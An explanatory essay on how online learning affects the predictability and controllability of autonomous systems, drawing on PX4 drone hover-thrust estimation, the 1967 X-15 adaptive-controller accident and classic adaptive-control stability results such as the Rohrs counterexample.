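# How Learning During Operation Changes the Predictability and Controllability of Autonomous Systems

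## The decision loop, and what changes when part of it keeps learning

An autonomous system is a machine or program, such as an aircraft autopilot, warehouse robot or software agent, that repeatedly senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts, without a person choosing each action. Engineers usually test one and then run it in the form they tested. Some systems, though, keep learning in service, using data from their own operation to change how they behave. These systems can cope with damage, wear or weather that their designers did not foresee, but after a while they differ from the versions that passed the tests. The problem is older than modern AI. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) covers seven decades of adaptive control, the branch of engineering that handles uncertainty about a machine's behavior by adjusting its controller in real time.

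### A drone that holds its height

A decision loop is a repeating cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts, and each action changes what it senses next. A small four-rotor drone hovering at ten metres repeats this cycle many times a second. Software estimates its height and vertical speed from barometer and accelerometer readings. A controller compares the estimate with the target and calculates the thrust. The motors deliver that thrust, which moves the drone and changes the next readings. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study by NASA and Honeywell for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), divides the cycle into collecting, analysing, deciding and acting. Military writers use a similar cycle, John Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act loop.

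PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, has a small piece of learning inside this loop. A drone hovers when its thrust equals its weight. The share of full thrust at which that happens is the hover thrust, and PX4's height controller uses it as a base, adding thrust when the drone is too low and taking some away when it is too high. If thrust rises in proportion to the command, the vertical acceleration is

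*a* = *g* (*T*/*h* − 1)

where *T* is the commanded share of full thrust, *h* the true hover thrust and *g* the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s². PX4's *Parameter Reference* gives 0.5 as the preset base value. Suppose a light drone with strong motors really needs only 0.25. The preset value alone would then push it upwards at 9.8 m/s², and the rest of the controller would have to cancel the push.

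PX4 learns *h* in flight so that users don't have to find it themselves. The software predicts the acceleration from its current estimate, compares the prediction with the measured acceleration, and adjusts the estimate to reduce the difference. According to PX4's *HoverThrustEstimate (UORB message)*, the software also reports the uncertainty of the estimate, a score for how much the latest measurement differed from the prediction, and a flag for whether the estimate is valid.

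### Fixed systems and online learning

With the estimator switched off, the drone is a fixed system. Its parts may wear, but the rule that turns readings into commands stays the same. A fixed system can still contain a learning element, meaning any part whose parameters, memory or rules come from data. For example, engineers can train a neural network in the laboratory, then freeze it before flight. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) calls this "learned AI" and distinguishes it from "learning AI", which keeps changing in the operating environment. Engineers can check each version of a learned system, but a learning system changes too often for that, so the FAA wants the assurance to cover the learning process itself. Learning that continues during operation is usually called online learning, whether or not the system uses the internet.

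A system can change its behaviour without learning online. Many autopilots look up their settings in a table, for instance by airspeed, so they respond differently at different speeds. Wilkinson and colleagues classify these as non-adaptive because engineers worked out every entry in advance. An adaptive system refines its parameters using its own measured performance.

Online learning thus wraps another loop around the decision loop. Write the controller as a rule *u* = π(*x*, θ), where *x* is the sensed state, *u* the command and θ the parameters. In a fixed system θ is constant. In a system with online learning, the adaptation loop measures how the decision loop performs and changes it:

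θ(new) = θ(old) + η × correction

The factor η is the adaptation rate, which sets how much one observation changes the learning element. Wilkinson and colleagues describe the usual trade-off, in which a high rate can produce violent transients and poor stability, while a low rate can leave the machine badly tuned for too long. PX4 users manage this trade-off with a single setting, which they lower for a steadier estimate of hover thrust and raise if they expect the true value to change quickly.

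*Adaptive Control*, a graduate textbook by Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011), explains that the mechanism may adjust either a model of the machine or the controller. In indirect adaptive control, the learning updates a model, and the controller computes its settings from that model. In direct adaptive control, the learning sets the controller's parameters directly. The hover thrust estimator is indirect because it learns a fact about the drone.

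*Learning on the Fly* (Pan, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes a University of Zurich research drone whose decision and learning loops run separately, at different rates. A neural-network policy issues 50 commands a second. Every 3 seconds, a second process refits a correction to the drone's physics model, using the last 2 seconds of flight data when the drone is hovering. Every 5 seconds, a third process retrains the policy in a simulator that includes the correction, so each policy issues about 250 commands before it is replaced.

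The benefit can be large. In simulated hovering under a strong steady push, the drone settled 1.23 m from its target without policy updates and 0.105 m away with them. Pan and colleagues also compared their method with DATT, a network whose weights stay frozen but which receives a running estimate of the disturbance. Within the range of disturbances used in DATT's training, the frozen network often did as well or better. When flying a circle in still air, the drone strayed 0.058 m on average with DATT and 0.167 m with the policy that kept retraining. Under the strong push, which was outside that range, the drone crashed on both test courses with DATT but kept flying with the retrained policy. On this evidence, online learning is useful mainly in conditions that designers did not foresee, for which they also have the fewest tests.

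It also makes the two loops depend on each other. The policy decides where the drone flies, the flight supplies the data, and the data shape the next policy. Pan and colleagues call this dependence a limitation of their method, because bias or noise in the learned physics can slow or spoil later learning.

### Predictability

Predictability is how tightly someone can bound a system's behaviour in advance, given what they know of the system and its surroundings. It depends on how far ahead they look. Online learning makes little difference to predicting the next action, because an engineer who can read the drone's current estimate and sensor data can compute the next motor command, just as they could for a drone that doesn't learn.

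To predict how a fixed drone will behave over months, an engineer needs to know what conditions it will meet, because it will respond to each one as it did in testing. For a learning drone, the engineer also needs to know the order of those conditions, because earlier flights set the parameters for later ones. Wilkinson and colleagues state that nobody can predict an adaptive system's performance without knowing its learning history.

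A crash reported on PX4's user forum shows that the same drone, with the same code and settings, can fly safely or dangerously depending on whether it has flown since it was last switched on. A user, zhefanxu, described a drone that took off, rose steadily for a few seconds and then shot upwards at full throttle. The pilot pulled the throttle stick to zero, but the logged thrust stayed at 100%, so the pilot cut the motors and lost the aircraft. The drone's true hover thrust was about 25%, but the owners had left the preset value at 50%. A developer, bresch, explained that the thrust jumped when the software began to use its learned estimate of hover thrust. Normally the integrator, a running sum of past errors inside the controller, absorbs the difference between the preset and learned values, but here the difference was too big. The team then noticed that the jump came only on the first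 flight after a restart, and bresch confirmed that this was because the software keeps the learned value until the next reboot.

Designers can recover some long-range predictability by limiting what the system may learn. By default, PX4 keeps the estimate within 0.2 of the preset value, so between 0.3 and 0.7. For a drone that actually hovers at 0.5, the formula above shows that a wrong base value can then cause an error of at most 0.4 *g*, about 3.9 m/s² up or down, after any number of flights in any order. The bound limits the worst error but does not determine which value the drone will have learned by March. Designers can calculate this limit because a single number has a simple effect on the thrust. No comparable algebra exists for a network with thousands of weights, and testing cannot replace it, since real-valued parameters can take infinitely many values even within a narrow range.

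Predictability also depends on what one wants to predict. Nobody could predict the Zurich drone's network weights a minute ahead, but its position under a strong push was easier to predict with learning than without. With the updated policy, the drone ended closer to its target, and its results varied less between starting points. As long as the learning works, it can make a machine's results more predictable even though its inner workings become less so.

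### Controllability

In control engineering, a system is controllable if some control signal can bring it to a chosen state. This depends on the machine and its actuators, so learning cannot make an uncontrollable system controllable. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that a failed actuator can put a state out of reach of any controller, adaptive or not. For the people in charge, controllability also means being able to steer the system, stop it and undo its changes. A PX4 pilot steers with the sticks, can turn off the learned estimate with one setting, and can erase it with a restart.

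The crash shows the difference between these senses. While the drone climbed, it was still controllable in the engineering sense, because less thrust would have brought it down. But the pilot's stick did nothing, and the only control left was one that destroyed the aircraft.

A system can also be predictable but not controllable, or the reverse. Once the pilot had cut the motors, the drone was highly predictable, since anyone could calculate roughly when it would hit the ground, but no signal to its dead motors could have held it up. A delivery drone that picks up a different load at every stop is an example of the reverse. Before the morning's first flight, nobody can predict what hover thrust it will have learned by the afternoon, but the pilot can still send it to any height within its power, land it, or restore the preset value. Online learning mostly threatens prediction over long periods,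 but it also threatens control when the learned change acts faster than a person can respond or when nobody has kept a way to reverse it.

### What a designer can fix at each stage

Learning can occur at any stage of the decision loop, and at each stage the designer can still hold something constant. The table splits "decide" into three steps because learning can change the model, the objective and the choice of action separately. The drone's figures are PX4's default settings.

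| Stage | What a designer can fix | On the drone | What online learning there puts in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense | Sensor types, ranges and sampling rates | A 30 Hz filter on the accelerometer signal to the controllers | Whether a reading still means what it meant in testing |
| Model | The structure of the model and the range of each parameter | One learned number, within 0.2 of its preset value | Whether the model fits the machine or only recent noise |
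| Set the objective | The quantity to optimise and its weights | Keep the height error small | Whether a better score still means better behaviour |
| Choose an action | The permitted actions | Tilt of at most 45°, upward acceleration of at most 4 m/s² | Which of the permitted actions the system will pick, and in what order |
| Act | Actuator limits | Total thrust between 12% and 100% in height control | Whether the same command still produces the same motion |

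Designers most often keep the model's structure fixed. According to *From Model-Based and Adaptive Control to Evolving Fuzzy Control* (2025), classical adaptive control adjusts coefficients and gains but assumes a fixed structure, while newer "evolving" schemes also change the structure. A compromise is to keep the known physics and learn only what it leaves out. The drone in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) uses standard rigid-body equations plus a neural network that learns the remaining error.

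Limits at the end of the loop are attractive because they apply regardless of what the earlier stages have learned, but they are coarse. Full throttle was within the actuator limits of the drone that crashed. Correct behaviour at one stage also doesn't make up for an error at another. In a forum report titled *Altitude Mode*, a user described a PX4 drone that climbed while its velocity estimate showed a descent. The controller added thrust, as it should for a sinking drone. The fault was in state estimation and arose without online learning, but a learned error at the sensing stage would affect later stages in the same way.

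For this reason, designers also control what data the learning element learns from. PX4 tests whether each acceleration measurement is close enough to the prediction, by default within three standard deviations. It also gives measurements less weight when the drone moves fast, because air pushing on the airframe then biases the estimate.

### Five jobs for adaptation

How much trouble online learning causes depends on its role. Wilkinson and colleagues distinguish five roles in aviation: monitoring, parameter estimation for performance, parameter estimation for robustness, control reconfiguration, and planning.

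Monitoring uses learned patterns to spot faults, for example in an engine's health data, and planning finds good routes or trajectories. Both usually run offline, so a person or another program can check the result before anyone acts on it. When they run in real time, there is no pause for that check. A learned monitor can raise false alarms or miss real faults, which matters most if an alarm triggers an automatic response. A learned planner needs a separate runtime monitor, which watches the system in operation and reports when it exceeds a limit. It also needs a fallback, a simpler verified behaviour that takes over when the learning goes wrong.

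Parameter estimation for performance is the easiest of the in-flight roles to contain. Designers of conventional systems choose cautious values for quantities that affect efficiency, and an online estimate can recover some of the efficiency lost. Wilkinson and colleagues propose setting a safe range for the parameter beforehand. If the estimate leaves that range, a monitor flags a failure to converge and returns the parameter to a fixed value, such as the middle of the range. Because every value in the range is safe, it does not matter for safety which one the learning algorithm finds, and the remaining task is to show that the jump back to the fixed value does no harm.

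The PX4 drone has exactly these parts, and it illustrates three conditions the argument depends on. First, the range must include the correct value. With the current default settings, the estimate for the drone that crashed could not fall below 0.3, but the drone needed 0.25. Second, the fixed value must be sound on its own. In *Is it possible to remove or restrict the setting of MPC_THR_HOVER?*, a user turned the estimator off in simulation, set the hover thrust to 0.12 and crashed. Third, the switch between values must be gradual. The jump that caused the crash in zhefanxu's flight was from the preset value to the learned one, the reverse of a fallback, but the hazard is the same, and bresch's remedy was to introduce the learned value slowly.

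Parameter estimation for robustness is harder, because the controller now computes its own settings from the learned values. An error within the permitted range not only wastes some fuel but also reduces the margin that keeps the aircraft stable, and the sudden switch to a fallback may itself disturb the controls.

In control reconfiguration, the most far-reaching use of learning, the system sets the controller's parameters directly from the aircraft's response, as in direct adaptive control. Wilkinson and colleagues think it may offer the greatest gain in robustness, and perhaps the only way to stay stable when the aircraft or its surroundings have changed far beyond what the designers assumed. They also warn that it may be infeasible to set bounds for the parameters or to provide a baseline to return to. Both the benefit and the difficulty come from operating outside the designers' assumptions.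 If a wing loses part of its surface, for example, the safe settings depend on damage that nobody measured in advance, so bounds set for the intact aircraft may exclude the settings it now needs. The original controller is the obvious fallback, but the system adapted because that controller could not cope. Without reliable bounds or a reliable fallback, the case for safety may depend entirely on what engineers can prove about the adaptation before the aircraft flies.

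## The X-15 accident of 1967: a controller that set its own gain

Limiting what a system can learn and giving it a fallback in case the learning fails do not guarantee a safe aircraft. The third X-15, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew to the edge of space, had both safeguards. Its control system, the Honeywell MH-96, adjusted one number for each axis of rotation, always between a set minimum and maximum, and a simpler channel with fixed settings ran alongside. On 15 November 1967 the aircraft broke up in a dive, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

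### How the MH-96 found its gain

The MH-96 adjusted its own gain, which is how strongly a controller responds to an error. In pitch (nose-up and nose-down rotation), the gain was the number of degrees the tail surfaces moved for each degree per second of error in the aircraft's rotation rate. With a gain of 0.5, for example, an error of 4° per second moved the tail surfaces by 2°. An aircraft wallows if the gain is too low and oscillates if it is too high, because each correction overshoots and creates the next error. Oscillation begins at a value called the critical gain.

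On the X-15, the critical gain varied greatly during a flight. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) gives a range of dynamic pressure, the pressure of the oncoming air, from almost zero to 1,889 pounds per square foot. A tail movement that turned the aircraft sharply at low altitude had almost no effect at the top of its arc. On the other two X-15s, the pilot chose from a set of fixed gains. Honeywell designed the MH-96 to find a suitable gain without any air measurements.

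It worked in four steps:

1. A simple model converted the pilot's stick movement into the rotation the aircraft ought to have, with a lag of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll.
2. The system compared this with the rotation that the gyroscopes measured, multiplied the difference by the gain and moved the tail accordingly.
3. A filter picked out of the tail commands the frequency at which the loop would first start to oscillate.
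4. If that oscillation was weaker than a preset level, a motor raised the gain. If it was stronger, the motor lowered the gain.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the signal that drove the last step as

*y* = |*G* δ| − *k*

where δ is the command to the tail, *G* the filter and *k* the preset level. The gain fell when *y* was positive and rose when it was negative. The tail was therefore supposed to tremble slightly throughout the flight, with the gain as high as the air allowed.

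The controller could set the wrong gain because *y* measures only an oscillation in the command signal, which other signals can add to or hide. *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, by the NASA researchers Thompson and Welsh, describes errors in both directions. Turbulence, electrical noise and stick movements contain some of the same frequencies as the oscillation, so they pushed the gain below its critical value. Large, slow signals could fill the whole range of the electronics and hide the small oscillation, and then the gain rose above its critical value.

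### What the pilots got from it

NASA used the system on 65 flights, to a maximum altitude of 354,200 feet (108 km). It held the damping ratio, a measure of how quickly oscillations die out, at about 0.5. On the fixed-gain aircraft, the ratio varied but stayed above 0.3 at reasonable dynamic pressures. Pilots could not tell the difference, and they rated both systems much the same for climb, approach and landing.

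Pilots noticed the effect of the MH-96's higher gain during reentry, when it damped out most of the swinging before the air thickened and the deceleration forces built up. The fixed-gain system often hadn't finished by then, and a pilot who tried to damp the rest by hand could easily make it worse, because the frequency of the swinging kept changing. In the simulator, NASA altered the X-15's aerodynamics until it was impossible to fly unaided, and the handling with the MH-96 remained acceptable.

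The controller's hardware was also reliable. Only two persistent failures affected performance in the 65 flights, and the pilot noticed just one of them. Maintenance technicians found eight other failed components that had not affected performance in flight, partly because the remaining channel raised its gain to compensate. Designers hope adaptation will compensate for such faults, but this also means the pilot gets no warning of them.

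Even so, pilots had mixed feelings about the MH-96. The stick no longer gave the usual cues as the aircraft slowed, and some felt that the aircraft resisted coming down on landing. Thompson and Welsh attribute this to the stick commanding a rate of rotation, which a fixed-gain system could also have done. They were unconvinced that the X-15 needed adaptation, since the fixed-gain aircraft had handled satisfactorily beyond Mach 6. NASA's evaluation supports this view for most of the flight but rates the adaptive aircraft superior outside the atmosphere. The case for the MH-96 therefore rested on its performance at high altitude, where Adams got into trouble.

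### The flight of 15 November 1967

Barshi, Statler and Orr, in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, give a timeline of less than five minutes. A B-52 released the X-15 at 10:30:07, at a height of about 14 km. One minute later, at about 27 km, the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip pod began to arc, and electrical noise spread through the aircraft. The noise lasted until 10:33:53.

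The noise drove the gains down. In the lower atmosphere this would have mattered little, because even the minimum gain gave acceptable handling. But in thin air the X-15 steered with small rocket thrusters, and to save fuel the MH-96 switched these on when the average gain rose above the 90% level and off when it fell below 60%. The rule worked as long as a high gain indicated thin air. Because noise kept the gain low, the thrusters were off for nearly the whole arc above the atmosphere, and nothing in the cockpit showed this. According to Thompson and Welsh, it was also bad luck that the thrusters had just come back on each time Adams was due to make a particular manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded.

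As Adams rocked the wings for an experiment, the nose began to drift slowly to the right. By the top of the climb, at about 80 km, it was about 15° off. He had also reported warning lights and the temporary loss of his pitch and roll dampers. Ground control kept telling him that he looked good, and at 10:33:01 that his heading was going in the right direction. Four seconds later he switched to a separate set of manual thruster controls, but he turned the nose further from the flight path, apparently because he misread an instrument. The nose was pointing sideways when the aircraft entered a spin at 230,000 feet (70 km) and near Mach 5, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014). Adams reported the spin at 10:34:01.

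During the spin, the gain error reversed. Large commands and fast rotation masked the small oscillation, so the gains rose to their maximum. A circuit meant to detect failed gyroscopes also switched off the yaw damper, because the aircraft was yawing at more than 20° per second. Even so, some combination of Adams's inputs and the aircraft's own stability ended the spin after three turns, at an altitude of about 37 km, with the aircraft upside down in a 45° dive.

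Adams might have survived the descent from there. But at 10:34:37, seven seconds after the spin ended, the tail surfaces began to swing up and down together through 20°, at their top speed of 26° per second. The pitch gain should have fallen as the air thickened, but it did not. Because the same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, Adams lost effective control of both. The aircraft broke up 17 seconds later, at an altitude of about 18 km.

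### How a speed limit sustains an oscillation

An actuator that is too slow does more than move the tail late. It can keep an oscillation going that a faster one would damp. Suppose the controller orders the tail to swing by *A* degrees either side of centre, with each cycle taking *T* seconds, and the tail can move at no more than *R* degrees per second. If the order changes much faster than this, the tail travels at constant speed, turning round each time the order crosses its position, and its motion becomes a sawtooth. In half a cycle it covers *RT*/2, so it reaches only

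*D* = *RT*/4

either side of centre, and it lags behind the order by an angle φ, where

cos φ = *D*/*A*.

On the last flight *R* was 26° per second and *D* was 10°, so each cycle lasted about 1.5 seconds. If the controller commanded a swing of 20° to either side, the tail would have lagged the command by 60° of phase, or a sixth of a cycle. For a 40° command the lag would have been about 76°, and for very large commands it approaches 90°.

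A damper works by pushing against the aircraft's current rotation. If the push comes a quarter of a cycle late, it provides no damping. Any further delay, from the servo or the hydraulics, makes the damper push with the rotation, which strengthens the oscillation. The speed limit also caps how far the tail can move in each cycle, so the oscillation eventually settles at a steady size, which engineers call a limit cycle. The MH-96 relied on a tiny limit cycle to find its gain, but the one in this accident was large enough to destroy the aircraft.

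The gain matters because it sets *A*. At a high gain, even a modest rotation produces an order that the tail cannot follow, which causes a long lag. Lowering the gain shrinks the order until the tail can keep up and the damping returns. Adams could have lowered the gain by hand. Thompson and Welsh write that he did not because nothing indicated trouble, or because of the violent motion or the g-forces. In the terms used for the PX4 crash, the aircraft had a way to undo the adaptation, but the pilot lacked the information and probably the time to use it.

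### How much to blame the adaptation

The original accident board looked partly at the pilot. It recommended screening future X-15 pilots for vertigo and adding a heading display to the control room, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. Specialists in adaptive control have focused on the controller. Dydek (2007), in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, uses the crash to illustrate the danger of adaptive controllers without proven stability.

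Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky tested this idea by simulating the flight. They combined a model of the X-15's motion in all six degrees of freedom with a reconstruction of the MH-96. They represented the electrical fault as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, 80 seconds into the run. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15° off heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spinning dive, with oscillations that stopped the gain from correcting itself. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin.

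Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller and introduced the same fault. The aircraft finished the flight almost as accurately as an undamaged one. The new controller had a conventional baseline tuned at ten points along the planned path, and its adaptation allowed for weakened or fully deflected control surfaces. It also had a mathematical proof of stability. They conclude that with such a design all of the X-15's roughly 200 flights would have ended safely.

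That is far more than the simulation can support. The simulated fault is one that the new controller was specifically built to handle, and it differs from the one in Thompson and Welsh's account, where noise lowered the gains and switched off the thrusters. The simulated aircraft has an engine, two tail surfaces and a rudder, but no thrusters. Its actuators can move at most 30° either way, but the paper describes no limit on their speed. The new controller also used more measurements than the MH-96, so its success cannot be credited to better adaptation alone. The simulation does show that the MH-96 could lose control after a sudden change on one side of the aircraft, and that a later design could cope with that change.

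In a longer paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010) still describe their replacement controller as accommodating limits on the size of control movements. Later in this line of work, Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate*, modified the adaptive rules to account for limits on both the size and the speed of control movements, and tested the result in three flight simulations.

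Jeb Orr, a control engineer at Draper Laboratory, worked with NASA on a different reconstruction, which used flight data as well as analysis and simulation of the MH-96 to trace the accident through the electrical system, controls and instruments together. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the underlying cause was management's failure to require environmental tests of experimental equipment, and that the more immediate cause was that neither the aircraft's systems nor ground control alerted Adams to the problem. They think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had called it off when the malfunctions appeared.

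Barshi and colleagues focus much of their attention on the cockpit display. The main attitude instrument had a second mode for precise pointing, which pilots used only occasionally, and the instrument did not show which mode was on. After Adams took manual control of the thrusters, his inputs were consistent with the normal mode, but the instrument was in the precise-pointing mode. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected his flying during the boost or the experiments.

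The same analysis still lists the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor, and attributes the break-up to the loads from that oscillation. It adds that Adams should have disengaged the system when he took manual control, which would probably have prevented the oscillation. In 1970, Thompson and Welsh had similarly held that the adaptive feature "cannot be absolved". They acknowledged that faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have avoided the final problem, but argued that in theory the feature should have worked despite such practical compromises.

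The adaptive gain seems to have contributed to the accident twice, first by switching off the thrusters and then by staying high in the dive. A fixed gain would have done neither. But both times the adaptive gain appears to have done damage through a component connected to it, and a better rule for setting the gain would not have fixed the display or the arcing motor.

### What designers could have known

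Nobody could have predicted the whole sequence, but engineers had seen most of its parts before, except for the motor, whose specifications they did not have. The experiment had flown at lower altitudes without trouble, and they assumed it would be safe higher up, where thin air lets high voltages arc. A test at low pressure could have revealed the problem.

Engineers had seen the link between the gain and the thrusters before the first flight. When they connected the MH-96 to NASA's ground simulator, a sharp movement of the stick could lower the gain enough to switch the thrusters off. They filtered out most of the effect of stick movements and made the switching tolerate brief dips in the gain, but the noise on the last flight lasted nearly three minutes.

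Actuator speed limits had caused trouble as early as the X-15's first flight in 1959, when the aircraft oscillated in pitch with the tail at its speed limit. The simulator later showed that large commands to the MH-96 could saturate the tail and might leave the aircraft without roll control. Engineers slowed the servos to match the tail and changed the gain circuit so that it reduced the gain faster, which cured the shaking they had noticed in the stick but not the underlying problem. NASA's evaluation describes two flights on which the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll because pitch was using all the available control, one of them after a fairly modest pitch command. The pitch gain was at its maximum, well above the critical value. *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi, 2025) reports that the MH-96 often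 hit its speed limits and produced limit cycles in flight.

In a NASA article on the lessons of the accident, Orr argues that fairly simple mathematics can predict this behaviour. He recommends describing-function analysis, a technique from the early twentieth century. The engineer assumes that the loop is already oscillating as a sine wave and replaces the nonlinear component with two numbers, its effective strength and its lag, which depend on the size of the wave. For the tail with a 20° order in the example above, the strength is about 40% and the lag about 60°. The engineer then looks for a size and frequency at which the wave would travel once round the loop and come back unchanged. If there is one, the loop may be able to sustain that oscillation.

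The answer is approximate because the method treats a sawtooth as a smooth wave, and Orr wants engineers to check it by simulation. A simulation covers only the flights that engineers choose to run, and this oscillation needed an unusual combination of high gain, thickening air and a large disturbance. Orr says designers who relied on simulation alone "may not have found this case". The approximate method covers every size of disturbance at a given gain and flight condition, so it could have revealed the danger at maximum gain even if nobody had imagined a spin, a misread display or a faulty motor.

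## What a stability proof for an adaptive controller covers

The MH-96 flew without any proof that its adaptation was stable. By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had proved stability for several families of adaptive controllers. Four American engineers then simulated controllers from these families on a machine that seemed easy to control, and the controllers went unstable. The proofs were correct, but they relied on assumptions about the machine that no real machine meets. A system small enough to solve by hand shows how much depends on these assumptions.

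### A small controller with a complete proof

Take a machine with a single state *y*, which should stay at zero:

*y*′ = *ay* + *u*

Here *y*′ is the rate of change of *y*, *u* is the command and *a* is a constant that the designer does not know. If *a* is positive, *y* runs away when nothing corrects it. The controller pushes back in proportion to *y*, and raises its gain *k* for as long as *y* differs from zero:

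*u* = −*ky*,  *k*′ = *gy*²

The factor *g* is the adaptation rate. Together, the equations give *y*′ = (*a* − *k*)*y*, so *y* starts to shrink once *k* exceeds *a*, whatever *a* is.

The standard way to prove stability comes from the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. One looks for a quantity that is never negative and never increases, much like the energy of a swing with friction. In this case it is

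*V* = *y*²/2 + (*k* − *a* − 1)²/(2*g*)

and its rate of change is

*V*′ = *yy*′ + (*k* − *a* − 1)*k*′/*g* = (*a* − *k*)*y*² + (*k* − *a* − 1)*y*² = −*y*².

*V* cannot grow, so *y* and *k* stay within bounds set by their starting values. *V* also cannot fall below zero, so the sum of *y*² over all time is finite. Since this sum is finite and *y* changes at a limited rate, *y* must go to zero. The unknown *a* appears in the proof but not in the controller.

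The proof leaves open where *k* ends up. For that, consider (*k* − *a*)² + *gy*². Its rate of change is 2(*k* − *a*)*gy*² + 2*gy*(*a* − *k*)*y*, which is zero, so the quantity stays constant while the system recovers. If the gain starts at *k*₀ and something knocks *y* to *y*₀, the gain settles at

*k*(final) = *a* + √((*k*₀ − *a*)² + *gy*₀²).

With *a* = *g* = 1 and *k* starting at 0, the gain settles at 2.41 after an upset of 1 and at 4.16 after an upset of 3. Later upsets push it higher. In this system, the final gain depends on the sum of the squares of the upsets, regardless of their order, so an engineer needs that sum to know which controller the machine is now running.

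### Two short lags and some noise

Real actuators take time to respond. Suppose the command passes through two lags of 0.1 seconds each, which the designer left out of the model. Engineers call such omissions unmodelled dynamics. With *a* = 1 and a fixed gain *k*, the motion now obeys

0.01*y*‴ + 0.19*y*″ + 0.8*y*′ + (*k* − 1)*y* = 0.

An equation of this kind is stable if all its coefficients are positive and the product of the middle two exceeds the product of the outer two. The second condition is 0.19 × 0.8 > 0.01(*k* − 1), or *k* below 16.2. Above that limit, *y* swings back and forth about once every 0.7 seconds, going further each time.

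The machine's history now affects its safety. Engineers measure how far the loop is from instability by its gain margin, the factor by which the gain could rise before the loop becomes unstable. The margin is 6.7 after the upset of 1 and 3.9 after the upset of 3. By the formula above, about 230 separate upsets of 1 would bring the loop to its stability limit.

Sensor noise alone can push *k* past its limit, without any upsets. The controller squares its sensor reading, so errors in either direction raise *k*, and nothing lowers it. If the reading carries rapid noise with a typical (root-mean-square) size of 0.1, *k* rises by about 0.01 a second. Starting from 2.41, it passes the limit of 16.2 after about 23 minutes. For most of that time *y* stays close to zero, so a monitor that tracked only *y* would detect little. Past the limit, the growing oscillation raises *k* even faster.

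This happens only when both faults, the lags and the noise, are present. Without the lags, every gain above 1 is stable and the drift only wears out the actuator. If there is no noise, *k* stops rising soon after each upset.

### The Rohrs counterexample

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, studied model reference adaptive control, or MRAC. The designer writes down a reference model, a simple equation for how the machine ought to respond (the MH-96 had one too), and the controller adjusts its parameters to reduce the difference between the machine's output and the model's. In the simplest case,

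*u* = *fr* − *ky*,  *f*′ = −*gre*,  *k*′ = *gye*

where *r* is the target, *e* is the machine's output minus the model's, and *f* and *k* are the adjustable gains. When the target is zero, this is the small controller above.

The simulated machine was

*y* = [2/(*s* + 1)] × [229/(*s*² + 30*s* + 229)] *u*

in the engineers' notation where *s* stands for differentiation. The designer's model contains only the first factor, a machine that doubles the command and follows it with a lag of one second. The second factor is the unmodelled part, which behaves much like two extra lags of 0.07 seconds. The reference model asks for a lag of a third of a second. Rohrs and colleagues set *g* to 1 and started with *f* = 1.14 and *k* = 0.65. The stability test used above gives a limit of about 17 for a fixed *k*, so the starting point looks very safe.

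| Target | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1*t* | None | Growing oscillation, then instability |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8*t* | None | No instability seen |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1*t* | Instability |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8*t* | Output seems to settle, *k* drifts, then instability |
| 0 | Constant 3 | Output settles with an error, *k* drifts, then instability |

The table shows two different failures. At 16.1 radians per second, about 2.6 cycles a second, the extra lags delay the response by half a cycle, so each correction strengthens the oscillation it should oppose. The swings grew steadily at first, then very fast once the loop began to amplify them. When the fast growth began, the gains were still well inside the range that would have been stable if fixed. A loop can therefore become unstable even when every gain stays at a value that would be safe if fixed, because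 changes in the gains can themselves destabilise it.

The other failure is drift. The adaptation rule multiplies the error by a measured signal and adds up the result over time. If both contain a wave of the same frequency, their product generally has a nonzero average, and the sum grows without limit. Rohrs and colleagues describe this as an infinite gain, since a tiny steady input eventually produces an output of any size. The time to instability was inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance left in the output, as in the small system, where halving the noise would quadruple the 23 minutes. By contrast, a limited disturbance cannot make a stable linear control loop unstable.

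The proofs had assumed, above all, that the designer knew the machine's relative degree, which is roughly the number of lags between command and output. The designer had counted one lag in a machine that had three. Landau and colleagues list similar conditions for the discrete-time controllers in their textbook: a known delay, an upper limit on the complexity of the machine's equations, and a known sign for the effect of a command. A designer can often establish the sign, but counting the lags is harder because any machine shows more of them at high enough frequencies.

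Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues concluded in the 1983 version of their paper that existing adaptive algorithms could not be considered serious practical alternatives to other methods. In the 1985 version, they accepted these algorithms only where engineers can guarantee stability some other way, for instance by switching to a known stable backup controller.

### Persistent excitation and bursting

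In a commentary the journal printed beside the paper, the control theorist Karl Johan Åström accepted the simulations but thought infinite gain was only part of the explanation. He thought the more basic problem was that the controller was fitting two parameters to data that could determine only one.

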